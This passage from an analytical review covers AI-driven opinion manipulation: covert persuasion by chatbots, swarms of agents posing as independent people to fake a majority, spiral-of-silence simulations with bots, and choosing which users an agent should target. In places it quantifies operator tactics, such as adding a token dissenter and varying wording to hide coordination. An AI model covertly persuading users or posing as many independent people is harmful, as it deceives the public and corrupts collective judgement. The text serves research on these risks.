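The models themselves were capable of persuading people. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved participants by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models behind the chatbot. The figures Velez and colleagues report for different subsets of users give a better idea of what went wrong:

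| Group | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| Those who received at least one covert argument | 0.068 |
| The same, if the subject could have come up in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation partly because they were rare. Users received an average of 1.2 in eight weeks, and more than half received none, because users seldom talked about anything related to basic income. Among users who received at least one, the effect was twice as large, but still only a fifth of the open conversation's.

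Fading probably accounts for some of the rest. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among users with a recent opening, the effect was twice as large again. This comparison is weaker than the others because users' own behaviour determined who was in the subset, and because the effect falls to 0.087 when the window is extended to seven days.

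The last step, from 0.14 to 0.36, may reflect the length and focus of the conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, and a typical open one had 212. People in the open conversation were also thinking about the subject the whole time, and some may have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

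The experiment also provides little evidence about whether repetition increases the effect. The third of users with the most openings received 1.87 covert arguments each and the third with the fewest received 0.78, yet the effect was no larger among users with more openings. If each argument moved people by about 0.03 standard deviations, though, the expected difference between the two groups would also be only about 0.03, too small for this experiment to detect.

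Users in the covert group were more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. These differences were small, a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, and the covert group didn't use the chatbot noticeably less during the eight weeks. Still, an operator who made the arguments longer or more frequent to increase their effect would risk losing users.

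### How long a shift lasts

A month after the British trial, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure for the American election experiment at about a third. Lin and colleagues calculated the American figure by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. This method detects small effects well but also counts lasting changes that the conversation didn't cause.

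The longest record comes from a pilot for the covert experiment. For about a week in July 2026, the chatbot gave some users a favourable account of social media and mental health whenever the subject came up, and others a balanced one. The two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations during that week, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.06 after eight weeks. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero.

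Anchoring predicts this return towards earlier views, but the return doesn't prove that people have an anchor. People without one would also drift back if their friends and news sources hadn't changed.

Repeated conversations can move a person only so far, because each shift fades. Suppose a person has one conversation a month with a weight of 0.2, and 40% of any shift survives until the next. The shift eventually levels off, with the person 12% of the way to the agent's view just before each conversation and 29% just after. More frequent conversations would raise both numbers, if the person were willing to have them.

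### Labelling AI-written messages

Labeling an agent's messages as AI-generated may not lower its influence weight. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tests policy messages that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved readers by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

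Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, readers who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the AI less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. This may explain part of the disagreement, since people can think less of an author and still be persuaded.

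According to Waldron, all participants in the large British and election studies knew they were talking to an AI, and those in the election study also knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If people are less persuaded by an agent when they know it is an AI, the weights from these trials already include that effect. A label alone is therefore unlikely to push an agent's weight far below them, which is consistent with the newer labelling experiment.

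### A range for the influence weight

The British trial and the covert experiment give two very different values for w. Both calculations rest on these assumptions:

- The agent's position is the end of the scale.
- People who disagree with the agent start somewhere between the midpoint and the opposite end, and on average halfway between the two.
- A point means the same everywhere on the scale.
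- The covert arguments that one person received had equal effects, and none of the effect faded before the final survey.

Opponents in the British trial would then have started 75 points from the model's position and moved 15.2 points toward it, giving one conversation a weight of 0.20. The weight would be 0.30 if their average starting point was the midpoint of the scale, and 0.15 if it was the far end.

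In the covert experiment, the typical gap was 3 points on the five-point scale. People reached by an argument moved 0.094 points, or 3% of the gap. Each received about 2.7 arguments, so the weight of one argument was about 0.01. The last assumption is certainly too strict, so the weight immediately after an argument must have been higher. The open conversation in the same experiment had a weight of 0.49/3 = 0.16, close to the British figure, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.2 comes mainly from the kind of exposure rather than from the people or the subject.

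How often people meet the agent matters just as much. The shift averaged about 1.7% of the gap over eight weeks across everyone in the covert group, or 0.03% a day. At that rate, even people with no anchor would need more than six years to close half the gap.

An agent in a political forum has an advantage over a covert assistant because its readers are there to discuss politics, so it never has to wait for an opening. Its posts can also persuade people who don't reply. In the British trial, reading a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. But those participants had to read the message, while forum users skim. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment also see competing messages and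 can ignore any of them.

A reasonable starting weight is therefore about 0.01 per post for ordinary readers and 0.1 to 0.2 for those who get into a long argument with the agent. In a group with an average anchor weight of 0.05, raising the agent's weight from 0.01 to 0.2 would increase its eventual shift from 16% of the gap to 79%, but the agent would need to have a long argument with every member in every round. A mixture is more realistic. If 5 readers in 100 argue with the agent at a weight of 0.2 and the other 95 skim its posts at 0.01, the average weight is about 0.02, and half of the agent's influence comes from those five people. Both values come from conversations between one person and one machine, so they leave out the effect of replies from the rest of the group.

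## Apparent majorities: several AI agents that seem to agree

An operator who can run one agent can usually run fifty. If people simply average the opinions they see, the agents' weights add up, so five agents with an influence weight of 0.01 each have the same effect as one with a weight of 0.05. In a group with an average anchor weight of 0.05, going from one 0.01 agent to five raises the eventual shift from 16% of the gap to 49%. But someone who reads five accounts that agree may also infer what everybody else thinks. The distribution of opinion that a person sees, called the apparent majority, can differ from the true one.

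An apparent majority can change what people believe, because they may treat it as evidence that the others know something. It can also put pressure on people who would stand alone if they disagreed, though this may change only what they say. When people who disagree stop posting, the rest look even more united, though only who speaks may have changed.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose a reader is undecided on a yes-or-no question, with odds of 1 to 1, and hears from sources that are each right 60% of the time. Each yes multiplies the odds by 1.5, because a source is 1.5 times as likely to answer yes when yes is true (60%) as when it is false (40%). Five independent sources that all answer yes multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which justifies 88% confidence. If five accounts repeat one source, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 only once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's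 jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula: K independent sources that all agree are right with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^K), where p is the accuracy of each.

| Accounts that agree | Justified confidence if independent | Justified confidence if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |
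| 10 | 98% | 60% |

Even 60% is too high if an operator chose the agents' position in advance. Agents that would have said yes whatever the truth was provide no evidence, so the reader should stay at 50% no matter how many agree.

Readers usually can't tell whether the accounts are independent or copies, but even a small suspicion of copying should make a big difference to their confidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the five accounts are copies. Five independent sources of this quality all agree only 9% of the time, while copies always do, so seeing them agree should raise the suspicion from 10% to 56%. The reader's justified confidence in the shared answer is then 73%, down from 88% if the accounts were known to be independent. A four-to-one split justifies slightly more confidence in the majority answer, 77%, because copies wouldn't disagree. An operator trying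 to convince careful readers would therefore do better to have one agent disagree.

### Information cascades

Honest people can also produce agreement that rests on very little evidence. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this can happen when people choose one after another. Each person has a private signal, which in this example is right 60% of the time, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. The first person follows their own signal. If the second makes the same choice, the third knows that two signals favour it, so they should copy it even if their own signal points the other way. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have made that choice with either signal, and so copies too. Everyone after that does the same, and this pattern is called an information cascade.

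If people follow their own signal whenever the evidence is tied, a cascade starts as soon as one option is two choices ahead. The cascade favors the wrong option 31% of the time, no matter how many people join it. If 100 people had each reported their own signal instead, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

Two agents that post first can start a cascade among people who take them for honest participants. But people who understand how cascades work can easily break one. The evidence behind the crowd amounts to odds of 2.25 to 1, so someone with a contrary signal that is right 75% of the time (3 to 1) should go against the crowd, even if a hundred people have joined it. Someone who counts all hundred choices as separate evidence will follow the crowd instead.

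The argument assumes that people see others' choices but not their reasons. In a forum, people explain themselves, and readers can notice when the tenth comment adds nothing to the first. Copying is obvious when a scripted bot pastes the same text, but language-model agents can give a different reason each time, so that one operator's decision looks like the independent judgment of ten people.

### Whether people discount shared sources

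People often fail to discount agreement between sources that depend on one another, even when they could. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) broke an AI's advice down by the type of input behind it and showed people whether the parts agreed. Agreement changed how much people relied on the advice, although it did not indicate whether the AI was right. The paper also cites earlier work in which people treated dependent sources as independent, despite instructions to count only independent support. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often made the same mistake with correlated signals. These results fit the double counting in the network experiments that Dasaratha and He reviewed.

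*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is the closest test with several AI advisers. In it, 348 people predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made a first guess, saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases, and all had learned from the same 500 examples, so they weren't fully independent.

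Small panels of AI advisers improved people's accuracy compared with a single adviser, but larger panels did not improve it more. People relied on the advisers too much when they largely agreed. One dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Following the advisers when they agreed was partly sensible, because their agreement carried some information about the right answer. That wouldn't be true of agents that all argue for their operator's view.

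### One person among several agents

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the others about a third of the time. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that the effect peaked with a majority of three and weakened when even one person sided with the participant. Since the lines were easy to judge, social pressure is a more natural explanation for the conformity than participants treating the others' answers as evidence.

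Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether AI agents can create the same pressure. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Participants knew the agents were AI. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every group saw the same arguments in the same order, and only the number of agents presenting them differed.

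In a study by Song and colleagues, when the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved them 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that some people pushed back because five opponents felt like a threat to their freedom to decide, but with about 30 people in each group, chance could also explain the result. *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), in which people discussed two paintings, found that five agents shifted opinions significantly more than one. The two studies don't show how many agents it takes before adding more stops increasing their influence.

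The number of agents also had no effect on opinions about self-driving cars. When the agents agreed with participants, the number of agents didn't change how far participants moved in the agents' direction, but those who talked to five agents ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to three.

Participants felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one (3.8 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale for self-driving cars, and 3.7 against 2.9 for video games). They did not report that the group was more informative. When asked directly, 3% said they felt pressure from one agent, 12% from three and 20% from five. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The host agent that ran the discussion may have contributed to the pressure, since two participants mentioned it pointing out that the other agents all agreed.

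Lee and Lee kept the number of agents at three and varied how many disagreed with the participant. Each of the 127 participants talked to the agents, which were built on GPT-4o, in four rounds about one question of fact (such as whether koalas belong to the bear family) and one of values or preference (such as whether customers must always tip). In one group, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two supported them. In the third group, one agent opposed the participant at first, another joined it in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth.

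| Participants who switched sides at least once | Three opponents | One opponent | Spreading opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statement | 46% | 26% | 37% |
| Question of values | 12% | 9% | 9% |

On questions of values, how the agents were arranged made no difference to how far people's opinions moved. On factual statements, people with three opponents moved furthest from their first answer, but not always towards the agents. Of this group, 24% ended every round closer to the agents' side than they had started, 17% ended every round further from it, and the rest ended some rounds closer and others further away. The differences in how many people switched sides could be due to chance.

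Three opposing agents did not reliably move people further towards the agents' position than one did. Lee and Lee describe the average movement towards a unanimous group as close to zero, but the coefficients of their statistical model imply a shift of about 12 points out of 100 on factual statements, compared with about 13 points for a single opponent. Every group in the study talked to agents, so it is unclear how much of this shift came from people having second thoughts on their own. The two extra opponents seem to have unsettled people's views without persuading them further.

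The participants' comments suggest a reason. Some found unanimity reassuring, while others suspected that it was "coordinated or scripted". *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that some people dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. Participants also rated the agents as more trustworthy when one dissented than when all three opposed them. The arithmetic roughly supports trusting agreement less when it looks too perfect. Spreading opposition had a different effect. One participant said, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." On factual statements, people who watched the opposition spread also finished more confident in their answers than those who faced a single dissenter throughout.

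The two experiments seem to point to different reasons why the number of agents matters. Participants in Song's study reported pressure but no extra information, whereas the effect in Lee and Lee's study appeared only on facts, where agreement could serve as evidence. People may not notice when they treat agreement as evidence, so their own reports are a weak guide to what influenced them. The topics in Song's study also fit the idea that agreement serves as evidence. Song and colleagues found an effect on whether violent games promote violence, largely a factual question, but none on whether to allow self-driving cars, largely a policy question.

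Participants in both studies knew that the agents were AI. Tsuchiya and Baba report that people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to other people on simple perceptual tasks, but can conform more on uncertain tasks. Agents mistaken for people might therefore create more pressure to conform than the agents in these studies did, but neither study tested this.

### When people who disagree stop speaking

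In the 1970s the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence", in which people who feel outnumbered keep quiet, making their side look smaller and silencing more of them. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) traces the idea to attempts to explain last-minute swings in German elections. In that paper's model, even a majority can fall silent if the minority is cohesive, because majority members who speak up get little support and a lot of opposition.

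Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, turned the theory into a simulation and added bots. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reuse its rules for human users without the bots:

1. Each user has an opinion, for or against, that never changes. The two sides are about equal in size.
2. Each user has a willingness to self-censor, a random number between 0 and 1 that also stays fixed.
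3. In every step, a user counts the neighbours who openly support their opinion (s) and those who openly oppose it (o). The opinion climate is (s − o)/(s + o). Silent neighbours don't count.
4. The user adds the climate to a running total T, which starts between 0 and 1 and can't fall below 0. Their confidence is 2/(1 + e^(−T)) − 1. (The paper prints this formula without the −1, but confidence would then not stay between 0 and 1, as the paper says it does.)
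5. Users speak if their confidence is greater than their willingness to self-censor. Otherwise they stay silent.

Suppose Dana has a total of 0.8, which gives her a confidence of 0.38. Her willingness to self-censor is 0.3, so she speaks. Four of her neighbours openly agree with her and four disagree, so the climate is 0 and nothing changes. Then two bots join the other side. The climate becomes (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, and Dana's total drops to 0.6. Her confidence falls to 0.29, which is below 0.3, so she stops speaking. Her neighbours who agree with her now see one fewer supporter, which may silence some of them too.

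Because the total accumulates, a small disadvantage that lasts will also silence Dana, but more slowly than a large one. The model therefore tends to end with one side speaking and the other silent, even if the two sides started nearly even.

This sensitivity helps explain the paper's best-known result. Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarized setting, bots that make up 2–4% of the network can be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and the network's density. If "tip" means that the bots' side comes to dominate, the bots raise that side's chance of winning from about one in two to two in three, since two equal sides would have the same chance without bots.

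Bots also make up a large share of the accounts that speak at the start. By the rules above, only about 24% of human users are confident enough to speak in the first step. If bots always speak, 30 of them among 1,000 accounts make up 11% of those speaking, and their side makes up 56%, although only half the human users are on it. This advantage depends on an arbitrary choice of starting confidence. Cabrera and colleagues found that changing this choice barely affected the final state, but their simulations had no bots.

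The result depends most on the even split. In the same simulations without bots, when the minority made up less than about 30% of the population, almost none of its members were still speaking at the end. By the arithmetic of the first step, bots that support the smaller side of a 40–60 split would have to make up about 5% of accounts just to draw level with the larger side. The 2–4% figure therefore applies to questions on which a community is already evenly divided, and isn't a general threshold for bots.

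The network must also be well connected. Ross and colleagues found a stronger spiral in denser networks. When Cabrera and colleagues divided the users into ten communities, the speaking minority was about 20% when the communities were cut off from one another, but about 1.5% when they had enough links between them. An isolated community can keep a local majority, and its members then have no reason to fall silent.

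Nobody in this model changes their mind. *Modelling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* (2023) reaches a similar result with different rules. The majority stops speaking without adopting the minority's view. *When Opinions Polarize Without Persuasion* (Sohn, 2025) shows that expressed opinions can polarize without a matching split in private attitudes. This may be enough for an operator who wants to change what people say, but changing what they believe takes a further step.

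*The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) adds silence to the DeGroot rule, in which people update their opinions by averaging those of others. Suppose someone follows ten people, five with an opinion of 0 and five with an opinion of 100, so the average is 50. If four of those at 0 fall silent and the person averages only the opinions still visible, the average rises to about 83, although none of the ten has changed their mind. If the person also counts the last opinions the silent four expressed, the average stays at 50. Silence should therefore affect newcomers to a discussion more than people who have followed it from the start.

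The evidence for the full spiral is much weaker than the evidence that people sometimes censor themselves. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data to check their results against. They also cite research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their estimate of overall opinion. In the model, by contrast, the climate depends entirely on neighbours' visible opinions.

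### The synthetic consensus argument

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, combine several of these mechanisms. By a swarm they mean a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Such a swarm could create what they call a synthetic consensus. They present this as a conditional risk, greatest on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity. The argument has five premises:

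1. People take the swarm's agents for independent people.
2. By posting in many communities and liking one another's posts, the agents make their view look like that of the majority.
3. People overestimate how much information this agreement contains.
4. People revise their opinions according to what their peers seem to think, more than according to evidence.
5. People repeat the view themselves, so that the apparent majority becomes partly real.

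If all five hold, an operator can gradually change public opinion without anyone noticing.

The experiments support the third premise most, since people repeatedly treated agreement as informative when it wasn't. The premise has limits, though, because some participants became suspicious when agents agreed too neatly. This also bears on the first premise, since people can rarely tell a single AI-written text from a human one but may still notice that several accounts behave like copies. A swarm could make this harder to notice by varying its wording and including an occasional dissenter.

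In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, a few accounts could change which side looked dominant, but only where opinion was almost evenly divided. This doesn't show that a swarm could make a small minority look like a majority across many communities, and isolated communities would be harder to win over.

The fourth premise is the weakest. In Song's experiment, more agents making the same arguments moved people further, but on only one of the two topics. Lee and Lee found no effect from the number of agents when the questions were about values. None of these experiments tested whether peers' opinions mattered more than evidence. In the one-to-one trials, instructions to use facts usually made models more persuasive, which suggests that evidence does matter. A swarm may do better by giving people reasons and using its numbers to make those reasons look widely accepted.

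The fifth premise remains untested here, because each participant talked only to AI agents and had no other people to pass the view on to. The spiral of silence suggests that a swarm might not need people to spread its view. If enough opponents stop posting, the agents' view can dominate a discussion even if no person repeats it.

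## Position in the network: whom the agents reach

The calculations so far mostly assumed that everyone sees the agent. On a social network, only its followers do, and everyone else hears its view from other people, if at all. If people have no anchors and nobody else is persistent, the agent's position in the network affects only how long it takes to bring the group to its view. If someone else is persistent too, position also affects what people end up believing, because everyone who hears both, even indirectly, settles on a view between theirs.

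### Tracing an opinion back to its source

The random walk used earlier to explain capture moves from each person to someone they listen to. When there are several persistent participants, the walk stops at the first one it reaches. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a person's expected long-run opinion is an average of the persistent participants' opinions, each weighted by the chance that a walk starting from that person reaches that participant first. The starting opinions of participants who aren't persistent don't affect this average.

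In a line of five participants, an AI agent at one end always argues for 100, and Gus, at the other end, never moves from 0. Dev, Eli and Fay sit between them, in that order, and each splits their attention equally between their two neighbours. A walk from Eli is equally likely to meet either end first. A walk from Dev goes straight to the agent half the time and otherwise to Eli, so it meets the agent first with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. For Fay the probability is ¼. Dev, Eli and Fay therefore end up at 75, 50 and 25, each at the average of their two neighbours' positions.

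Now suppose that the operator can choose which of the three hears the agent and that people still divide their attention equally among those they hear.

| The agent's only listener | Dev | Eli | Fay | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Eli | 67 | 67 | 33 | 56 |
| Fay | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Eli is the best target, although he would give the agent only a third of his attention and Dev would give it half. When the agent is connected to Eli, Dev listens only to Eli and adopts his opinion. The last column also shows the agent's harmonic influence centrality, or how far the average opinion moves if the agent switches from 0 to 100. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) computes it by treating the network as an electrical circuit, in which persistent participants hold fixed voltages and everyone else settles at a voltage in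 between.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people meet one at a time at random, so their opinions keep fluctuating and these values are averages over time.

Position matters much less in some large networks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that nearly everyone has about the same average opinion if a random walk along the links can quickly get from anyone to anyone else and few links lead to persistent participants. Long before the walk meets one of these participants, its location barely depends on where it started. In such a network, the number of links an agent has should matter more than where those links are.

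### Choosing whom to target

An operator might try to turn an existing member of the network into a persistent participant, for example by paying a celebrity. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) suggests choosing people with many links, as a rule of thumb for making the group settle quickly. An operator who creates a new account instead has to win followers for it. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, calculated which followers would be most valuable to such an account.

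Hunter and Zaman collected tweets about Brexit and the Gilets Jaunes protests in France, along with the links between the users who posted them. A neural network scored each tweet from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and a user's opinion was the average score of their tweets. They assumed that users below 0.1 or above 0.9 never change their opinions and that the rest average what they read, giving more weight to accounts that post more. They then added one agent with an opinion of 1 that posted as often as an average user.

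Their algorithm picks the agent's followers one at a time, always adding the person who raises the average opinion most. This is much faster than comparing every possible set of 100 followers, and for the average opinion it guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result. A second version maximizes the number of people above 0.5:

| | Brexit | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the network | 104,755 | 40,456 |
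| Users treated as persistent | 23,705 | 1,973 |
| Other users above 0.5 at the start | about 6,000 | about 28,000 |
| Users who cross 0.5 when the agent has 100 chosen followers | 1,197 | 403 |

With 100 followers, the agent moved about 12 people per follower across the midpoint of 0.5 in the Brexit network and about 4 in the French one. Those people make up 1.5% and 1.0% of the users whose opinions can change. Hunter and Zaman suspect that the Brexit figure is higher because more people there started below 0.5. The average opinion rose fastest over the first 100 followers. Choosing targets by harmonic influence centrality worked better than choosing the users with the most followers, and choosing the most active users worked worst.

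These results are calculations from an averaging model, and nobody's opinion was measured before and after meeting an agent. The model also assumes that the 100 chosen people will follow the agent and read it like any other account. The counts don't show how far people moved, since someone who starts at 0.49 may need only a small shift to cross 0.5.

In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018), Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues used a similar model to predict opinions with and without the accounts they identified as real bots. A limited number of bots noticeably shifted the predicted opinions in some networks but had little effect in others, depending on how active the bots were, whom they were connected to and how the rest of the network was structured.

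### Opinions that harden with time

In Hunter and Zaman's model, people can become more stubborn over time, so each new post moves them less than the one before. If their stubbornness grows slowly enough, the group reaches the same final opinions as it would if stubbornness stayed constant.

Suppose someone gives their first post a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. Their opinion is then the plain average of their starting view and every post so far, so the starting view's share shrinks toward zero. If the weights fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the starting view's share never drops below half. The starting view keeps a lasting share only if the weights add up to a finite total. The same condition decided whether an agent could still capture people who were losing patience with it.

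Slow hardening makes the process take much longer. Someone whose opinion is the average of 1,000 earlier posts would have to see another 1,000 from the agent, and none from anyone else, to move halfway to its view. If each new post had a fixed weight of 0.01, 69 would be enough. The shifts in the Twitter networks are end states, and people with long-settled views might take years to reach them.

### When fewer links spread a view further

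In Hunter and Zaman's model, an extra follower can never reduce the agent's effect on the average opinion. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) found that extra links can reduce a bot's influence. They simulated 144 users in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Every user held three beliefs, with three possible versions of each. They added a bot with fixed beliefs, one of which no user held at the start. They varied the share of users linked to the bot and the share of all messages that it sent, both from 5% to 95%, and counted how many users ended up with the new belief.

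According to a regression on the results, having the most links rather than the fewest reduced adoption by about 17 percentage points on average, and having the highest activity rather than the lowest reduced it by about 21 points. "Weak" is relative here, because even the least active bot in this experiment sent seven to eight times as many messages as an average user.

A bot that converts its contacts too quickly prevents them from influencing people they could have persuaded, because the chance of adopting a belief from someone equals the share of beliefs the two already have in common. Suppose Dev and Eli agree on two of their three beliefs, and the bot changes Dev's mind on one of these. They still share one belief, so when Dev passes on the new belief, Eli adopts it with probability 1/3. If the bot also changes Dev's mind on the remaining shared belief before Dev persuades Eli, they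 have nothing in common and Eli no longer adopts beliefs from Dev.

Keijzer and Mäs also report that when the bot sent 15% of messages, the proportion of its indirect contacts who adopted the belief fell from 79% to 4% as its links increased. But these numbers fit the rest of their results only if they are shares of all users. When the bot was linked to 95% of users, only 5% were indirect contacts, so 4% of all users is most of that group. Adding the direct contacts who adopted the belief (5% of all users at first and 73% later) shows that the extra links reduced total adoption only modestly, from 84% to 77%.

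The two models make different assumptions about how people who are far apart influence each other. In Hunter and Zaman's averaging rule, a larger gap between opinions produces a larger shift. In Keijzer and Mäs's rule, people with nothing in common have no influence on each other. The British persuasion trial supports the averaging rule, since people who disagreed with the AI model moved further than the average participant. But its participants had agreed to the conversation. Online, people may never read someone they have little in common with, and Keijzer and Mäs point out that recommendation systems strengthen this tendency by ranking like-minded users higher.

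The models also differ on which users are the best targets. A bot linked to only a twelfth of the users was slightly more effective when those were the least connected users than when they were the most connected, possibly because small, tight circles reinforce a new belief. Weak bots kept their advantage under several changes to the network and to how users communicate, but Keijzer and Mäs call it "a largely untested hypothesis". Until someone tests it on people, it is mainly a reason not to assume that an agent with few followers is harmless.

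### Influence through a recommender

A recommender is the program that selects which posts each user sees. It learns from what people have reacted to, so an agent's activity becomes part of its training data. If that activity changes what the recommender has learned about users in general, it can change which of other people's posts appear in the feed of someone who has never seen the agent.

*Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) simulated 100 users whose opinions started around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, a recommender showed every user one post. It chose the post by predicting whether the user would react, based on the distance between the user's opinion and the one in the post. Users who reacted updated their opinion. Pescetelli and colleagues ran the simulation with and without a single bot whose opinion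 stayed at 0.8, keeping the other settings and the random seed the same.

The bot moved the average opinion by more than 10 points out of 100. Nearly every user's opinion differed between the runs with and without the bot, typically by 11 to 15 points, although only about two users reacted to the bot at any one step. With the bot present, the recommender also learned to treat distance between opinions as less of an obstacle to a reaction.

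This makes the indirect route plausible but doesn't show how much of the shift came through it. At two reactions per step, the bot drew about 180 reactions over the 90 steps in which the recommender chose posts. If these were spread at random, only about 16 of the 100 users would never have reacted to the bot. Those 16 could also have picked up its view from other users, as happens in any network. The comparison run removed the bot altogether, so it can't separate these routes. A better test would keep showing the bot's posts but leave its activity out of the recommender's training data.

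### Wiring that tilts a vote

In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues provide the best evidence that network position matters for people. They recruited 2,520 people online to play a voting game in groups of 24, split into two equal parties. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while watching a poll of six other players. They earned most if their own party got more than 60% of the final vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. Players whose party seemed to be losing therefore had a reason to switch.

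Every player appeared in the same number of polls, so nobody had more reach than anyone else, but one party could still use its reach more efficiently. With 24 players each seeing six others, the polls have 144 places, 72 for each party. If yellow players fill four of the six places in 18 polls, they use all 72 of theirs. Those 18 players then see yellow winning by four to two, while the other six players see only purple, which wastes half of purple's places. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts so that one party's votes go to waste.

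| Condition | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which either party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | none favoured | 55% |
| Wiring that favours one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | none favoured | 15% |
| Bots placed equally well for both parties | none favoured | 0% |

Network structure alone gave the favoured party an average of 57% of the vote (95% confidence interval 53% to 60%), and as much as 67% in a single game. This happened even though players knew that their polls covered only part of the group. However, they were voting to earn money, so the experiment shows that network structure can change people's behaviour but doesn't establish whether it changes their beliefs. Groups made up only of AI agents may respond differently, since *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found that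 network structure made little difference to them.

Stewart and colleagues found similar imbalances in real networks, including American political blogs in 2004 and Twitter discussions in 2010. They measured who could influence whom, but not whether any votes changed as a result.

The bots were well placed in the network, filled six of the 24 seats, and always voted for their own party. They affected the vote less than the network's structure did, and their party didn't win significantly more often than its opponent. But they did make a decision less likely. Only 18% of the games with bots on one side produced a winner, compared with 55% of those with balanced polls.

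## Critical mass: how many agents it takes to overturn a settled view

Critical mass is the share of persistent agents above which a group abandons its settled view for theirs. Under an averaging rule, each extra agent shifts the group a little further, but under some other rules, a few agents change almost nothing and a few more overturn a view everyone held. Researchers have put critical mass at 10%, at 25% and at many other figures, because the update rule determines whether it exists and how large it is.

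### Why averaging has no critical mass

Suppose a quarter of a large group holds a new view and nobody is committed to it. If each person copies another at random, as in the voter model, about a quarter will still hold it after the next round. If each person instead adopts the majority view among three people drawn at random, only those who draw at least two holders of the new view will adopt it. The share falls to 16% after one round and 7% after two, and the view soon disappears.

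A majority-following group therefore tends to return to the old view, and agents have to overcome that tendency. A copying group doesn't have this tendency, so any share of committed agents eventually overturns the old view. *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* (Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues, 2020) proves that in the voter model, where members copy one another, even slight constant pressure overturns the majority in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the size of the group.

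Anchors pull people back only in proportion to how far they have moved, so the outcome still changes gradually as the agents' share grows. If people have an anchor weight of 0.2 and pay equal attention to everyone, raising the agents' share from 10% to 12% moves the group's final position from 29% to 32% of the way to the agents' view.

### The one-ninth case

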